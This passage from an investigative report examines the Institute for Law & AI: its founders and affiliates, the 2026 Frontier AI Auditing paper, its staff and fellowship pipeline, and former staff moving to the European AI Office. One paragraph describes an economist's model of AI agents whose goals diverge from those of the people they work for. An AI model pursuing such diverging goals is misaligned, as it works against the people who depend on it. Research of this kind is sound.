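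People other than the founders also have ties to both institutes. Leonie Koessler, who works on the EU AI Act and on risk thresholds, joined GovAI from the German government, and an older GovAI profile describes her as a LawAI research affiliate too. She and Freund work at GovAI and are affiliated with LawAI, while O'Keefe works at LawAI and is affiliated with GovAI. Such affiliations seem to require little of either institute, and they give each access to specialists it would otherwise have to hire. The institutes' fields overlap enough for that to be useful, since Freund and Koessler are trained lawyers who mostly study what companies do.

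### Martínez, from MIT to Chicago

Martínez's career has been more academic. The University of Chicago Law School's *Eric Martínez* gives the dates. He finished his law degree at Harvard in 2019, the same year as O'Keefe, and became a research associate in brain and cognitive sciences at MIT. From 2020 to 2024 he was a research fellow at the Legal Priorities Project, later LawAI, while completing a doctorate in cognitive science at MIT. In 2024 he moved to Chicago as a fellow and instructor in law. The small sum LawAI paid him that year is consistent with his fellowship ending partway through the year.

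His best-known research is on why legal documents are so hard to read, a question he became interested in at Harvard Law School, according to MIT. He was lead author of a study that found that lawyers dislike legalese too. In 2022 he won an Ig Nobel Prize, an award for research that seems funny at first but is worth thinking about. He also studies how people and machines interpret law, which is directly relevant to LawAI's proposal for law-following AI because an agent can obey a statute only if it can work out what the statute means.

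His research post at LawAI ended when he moved to Chicago, but he stayed on the board, so he connects the institute to a leading American law school. He and Winter are the only founders whose main employer is a university.

### The paper on auditing AI companies

*Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) is the clearest recent product of these connections, with 48 authors from 27 organisations. The paper is dated January 2026, though LawAI lists it under February on both O'Keefe's and Freund's profiles. Brundage, the lead author, was at OpenAI when O'Keefe worked there and is now at AVERI, an institute that researches AI auditing.

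The paper addresses the problem that outsiders cannot check most of what AI companies say about safety, because much of the evidence is confidential, sometimes for good reasons, and takes expertise to interpret. Brundage and colleagues want independent auditors to examine this evidence in private and publish their conclusions, as accountants do with company finances. An audit would cover deliberate misuse, unintended behaviour by the AI, the theft of models or data, and social harms such as addiction to chatbots. Auditors would also look at the whole company, including its internal decisions and the models it uses but has not released, since a dangerous model can cause harm before anyone outside has access to it.

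The paper defines four "AI Assurance Levels" for how much trust an audit deserves. Level 1 is roughly the best that outside assessors manage now, and the paper recommends it as a minimum for every company no more than about a year behind the state of the art. At level 2, a near-term goal for the leading companies, auditors get more confidential information and rely less on what the company tells them. Levels 3 and 4 are not yet feasible. At level 4, auditors could rule out deception by the company about anything important.

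Several of the recommendations are legal. Brundage and colleagues want a body to supervise the auditors, modelled on the one that oversees accountants of American public companies, with the power to withdraw an auditor's accreditation. They also want legal protection for auditors and safety researchers who act in good faith and follow established practice. They worry that companies will shop around for lenient auditors or that auditors will depend too much on the companies paying them. LawAI's Charlie Bullock made a similar point about Illinois's law in July 2026, when he argued for federally licensed auditors.

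Several of the paper's authors have ties to LawAI, but only O'Keefe is listed under its name. Freund, one of four authors listed under GovAI, and Robert Trager, listed under the Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative, are two of LawAI's four directors. Gabriel Weil, listed under his law school, is a non-resident senior fellow at LawAI. Another author, Ketan Ramakrishnan of Yale, was O'Keefe's co-author on law-following AI.

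The paper was not a joint LawAI and GovAI project. In a field this small, a paper with 48 authors will include many people who already know each other. An author's note says that each person contributed to at least one section through writing, research or review, and that only Brundage necessarily endorses every claim, so O'Keefe and Freund may not agree with all of it.

The paper sets a stricter standard for such connections than the think tanks do. It recommends that auditors disclose their financial relationships and that people observe a "cooling-off" period before moving between AI companies and auditing. LawAI isn't an auditor, so these recommendations would not apply to it. But an auditing firm that wanted to assess OpenAI could hardly have a serving OpenAI employee on its board, as the Legal Priorities Project did until 2023.

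## Where do other staff come from, and where do they go?

LawAI's core staff grew from 20 to 28 during 2025, and at least four of its researchers started as summer fellows. Some of its former researchers now work at the European AI Office, which enforces the rules that LawAI's EU team studies. LawAI counts these moves as a success, but they raise questions about its independence.

### Growth and unfilled posts

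LawAI spent $5.1 million in 2025. About 71% of that, or roughly $3.6 million, went on core staff, including taxes and benefits. That is about $150,000 a person if the average headcount was 24. The rest paid for events, offices, contractors and the temporary fellows.

Winter expected the staff to grow by half in each of the next two years, which would mean about 42 people by the end of 2026 and 63 a year later. Growth was much slower in the first half of 2026. The annual report lists 28 staff, not counting three visiting and non-resident fellows. LawAI's *Team*, a list from June 2026, has 29, not counting four such fellows. The net gain of one came from adding a research scholar, an office manager and a programmes manager, while two names had gone from the list. More people may have arrived since, because LawAI was taking applications for year-long research posts until late April, and for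 a new academic fellowship until the end of July.

LawAI also wanted to hire three directors in 2026. The director of programs would run its fellowships and events for a salary of $130,000 to $240,000, and applications closed on 24 April. The second hire would be LawAI's "first dedicated talent professional", either a director of talent or a more junior recruitment manager, and applications were due by 6 March. The director of automated governance would study how governments, and the people and companies they regulate, could use AI for tasks such as checking compliance.

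The June list includes none of these directors and no recruitment manager. There is no public evidence that LawAI had filled any of the posts by December 2026. But several of its senior staff have changed titles since June, so the list is a poor guide to who held which post at the end of the year.

### From fellow to member of staff

The Seasonal Research Fellowship is the usual way in for people new to the field. For ten weeks, fellows work with a mentor on one of three tracks, which match LawAI's research teams. They also spend a week together in Washington or Cambridge. The next steps at LawAI are a one-year Research Scholar post and then a long-term job as a research fellow. Zlatko Grigorov seems to have taken the last step in 2026, since the annual report lists him as a research scholar and the June list as a research fellow.

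Applications for the seasonal fellowships rose from 638 in 2024 to 6,089 in 2025. Part of the increase came from adding a winter fellowship, which began in early 2026. The summer fellowship drew 4,971 of the 2025 applications, and the other 1,100 or so were presumably for the winter one. LawAI doesn't say in its annual report how many places it had, so these figures don't show how hard it is to get in.

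Alex Jumper came from the US State Department, where she was a lawyer in the Office of the Legal Adviser. She had also worked at the law firm Boies Schiller Flexner and clerked for two federal judges in Washington. After a fellowship on the US track, she became a research scholar. She co-wrote LawAI's *Building AI Surge Capacity*, a report on how the US government could bring in technical experts during a national security crisis involving AI.

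Madalina Nicolai had worked closer to industry, first at a Brussels public affairs consultancy that dealt with EU digital and competition policy, then on the public policy team of a semiconductor manufacturer. At another think tank, she studied how AI companies should report the results of tests on their models. She took LawAI's EU fellowship and became a research scholar working on general-purpose models. Her name is one of the two missing from the June list, but that alone does not show that she has left.

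Maarten Herbosch kept his university job when he joined LawAI's staff. LawAI's *Maarten Herbosch*, a profile from his time as a summer fellow, describes him as an assistant professor of AI and law at KU Leuven in Belgium. He is now also a Senior Research Scholar at LawAI, and Lawfare's *Maarten Herbosch* lists both posts. He has a master's degree in physics and a doctorate in law, a combination that few lawyers have and that LawAI says it is looking for.

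A fourth fellow, Hannes Bastians, is now a research scholar too, according to LawAI's *Hannes Bastians*. He studies how the makers of the most advanced models must report serious incidents and is an assistant editor of LawAI's commentary on the AI Act. He also has a leading role in LawAI's work on the German AI Safety and Security Institute.

Nicolai, Herbosch and Bastians all came through the EU track, so the EU team has depended heavily on its own fellowships. The AI Act's rules on general-purpose models were so new that hardly anyone had practised that law, so LawAI had to train specialists or borrow them.

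Thomas Lilamand is a principal administrator at the European Commission, on leave to work on LawAI's research into the AI Act, according to LawAI's *Thomas Lilamand*. He spent fourteen years as a lawyer in national and European administrations, including more than four in the Commission's Legal Service, which he represented in numerous cases before the EU courts. Koji Flynn-Do joined LawAI as chief of staff for US policy after co-founding Secure AI Project, which develops and campaigns for policies on the most advanced AI. LawAI's *Koji Flynn-Do* also lists earlier work for two philanthropic organisations, Longview Philanthropy and Founders Pledge.

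Other fellows return to their previous work. Henry Thompson, an economist at the University of Mississippi, used his fellowship to model AI agents whose goals differ from those of the people they work for. In his model, ordinary constraints such as budgets and government penalties can make such agents behave normally, so good institutions could partly substitute for solving the technical problem of aligning the agents' goals.

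### Moves to the European AI Office

Two former LawAI research scholars started work at the European AI Office in 2025. Two more former scholars and a former summer fellow had accepted offers to start there in 2026, but there is no public confirmation that they have started. LawAI doesn't name any of the five.

Five people is a much larger share of LawAI than of the AI Office. In autumn 2025, Transformer's *Hiring struggles are plaguing the EU AI Office* reported that the office had more than 125 staff and planned to recruit another 35 by the end of the year. The four research scholars alone equal half of LawAI's net growth in 2025. However, LawAI designed the scholar posts to last a year, so it expects most scholars to move on.

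The AI Office needed the recruits because it had over 100 responsibilities under the AI Act and still had no head for its safety unit. It advertised salaries of $55,000 to $120,000, lightly taxed, while technical staff at the leading AI companies could earn millions. Hiring took several months, and some candidates accepted other jobs while they waited. Staff must be EU citizens, and Transformer also reported political pressure to balance the nationalities. These obstacles are worst for engineers, whom AI companies pay most. The office can more easily attract young European lawyers who already know the AI Act, and LawAI had trained several.

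The office has also recruited from other organisations, including Google, the American research organisation RAND and the UK's AI Security Institute, which tests advanced models for the British government. At least two of the office's staff moved to the British institute in 2025. The institute had about 250 employees by August of that year and more freedom than the office to set pay.

The British institute also recruited Jade Leung, a former board member of the Legal Priorities Project. Transformer listed her among the institute's top hires and reported that she was advising the prime minister, Keir Starmer, on AI. LawAI says some of its fellowship alumni have also gone to the institute, but gives no names or numbers.

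### Three less certain cases

José Jaime Villalobos leads work on multilateral governance at the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit that tries to reduce the risks from powerful technologies. He has kept a formal tie to LawAI, which lists him as a research affiliate. The listing doesn't show when he took his current job or whether he came directly from LawAI.

Moritz von Knebel joined LawAI as a research scholar and rose to chief of staff, according to LawAI's profile of him, *Moritz von Knebel*, which was still online in April 2026. Neither the annual report's staff list nor the June list includes him. In the spring, LawAI advertised for a chief of staff to work closely with Winter, so von Knebel had probably given up the post or was about to. But LawAI didn't explain the vacancy in the advertisement, and he could have moved to different work for the organization.

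Suzanne Van Arsdale may have left LawAI, but no source confirms it or names a new employer. She is a former Justice Department and patent lawyer who wrote about the oversight of advanced models and insurance for AI risks. LawAI still described her as Senior Research Manager in July 2025 (*Suzanne Van Arsdale*), but neither staff list from 2026 includes her. LawAI said in the annual report that it was hiring a research manager for its American team, but gave the growing number of researchers as the reason.

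### Does the movement affect LawAI's independence?

LawAI's fellowships are partly meant to move people into government. When advertising for a director of programs, LawAI described the fellowships' aims as "identifying, attracting, training, and placing" legal talent, and wanted the director to help alumni find influential jobs. LawAI says on its "about" page that its network of alumni "is shaping AI law and policy from multiple angles", inside governments, AI companies and universities.

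LawAI also publishes interpretations of the law that the AI Office enforces, and Winter has advised the office.

These moves could lead the AI Office and LawAI to think alike. That risk is more realistic than the usual worry that officials will go easy on a company because they hope to work there later, since the AI Office does not regulate LawAI and the five people moved towards government. An official who learned the AI Act by helping to write LawAI's commentary will probably start from LawAI's reading of an unclear provision. If that reading is wrong, former colleagues are not the people most likely to notice. The commentary helps by also presenting the case for rival readings.

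A current LawAI researcher on a one-year contract who would like a job at the AI Office has a reason not to annoy it. It is hard to tell whether this has influenced anything LawAI has published. Winter's main public criticism of the office is that it lacks money and expertise, which its managers would have been happy to hear. Lilamand is in a similarly delicate position because he is studying a law that his permanent employer enforces, though LawAI discloses this in his profile.

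The institute's consulting work is harder to assess because LawAI doesn't name the "select governmental, nonprofit, and corporate clients" it says it advises. If one of the corporate clients makes general-purpose models, LawAI is advising a company whose regulator employs former LawAI staff. Nothing public suggests that any client has benefited from this connection. LawAI also thanks foundations and individuals for their support in its annual report without naming them.

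In 2026 LawAI advertised a two-year academic fellowship, paying $130,000 a year, for people who want to become law professors in the United States. It promised that funders would have no say in choosing the fellows, though it acknowledged that some employees have donated to the institute and may influence hiring. Funders would also have no power to direct or veto the fellows' work. Fellows would pick their own topics, reach their own conclusions and publish without LawAI's approval, even when they criticised LawAI or its funders. They could also ask for a firewall between themselves and the consulting business.

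The institute offered these terms because law schools would otherwise doubt the fellows' scholarship. The advertisement's promises cover only the academic fellows, but the same reasoning applies to research scholars who might later join a regulator. A firewall would arguably matter more for them, because they could then handle cases involving the institute's clients.

The best defence of the moves to Brussels is that the AI Office has few alternatives. Siddhi Pal of Interface, a European think tank, told Transformer that the pool of AI talent with European nationality is "very small". A regulator that refused to hire from think tanks would have to rely more on the companies it regulates, which would be a worse conflict. A compulsory gap between jobs, like the one proposed for auditors in the 2026 paper on auditing, would also make hiring harder for an office that was already losing candidates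 to delay. Keeping former LawAI staff out of any case involving a LawAI client would be much less of a burden, but the AI Office could apply that rule only if LawAI told it who the clients were.
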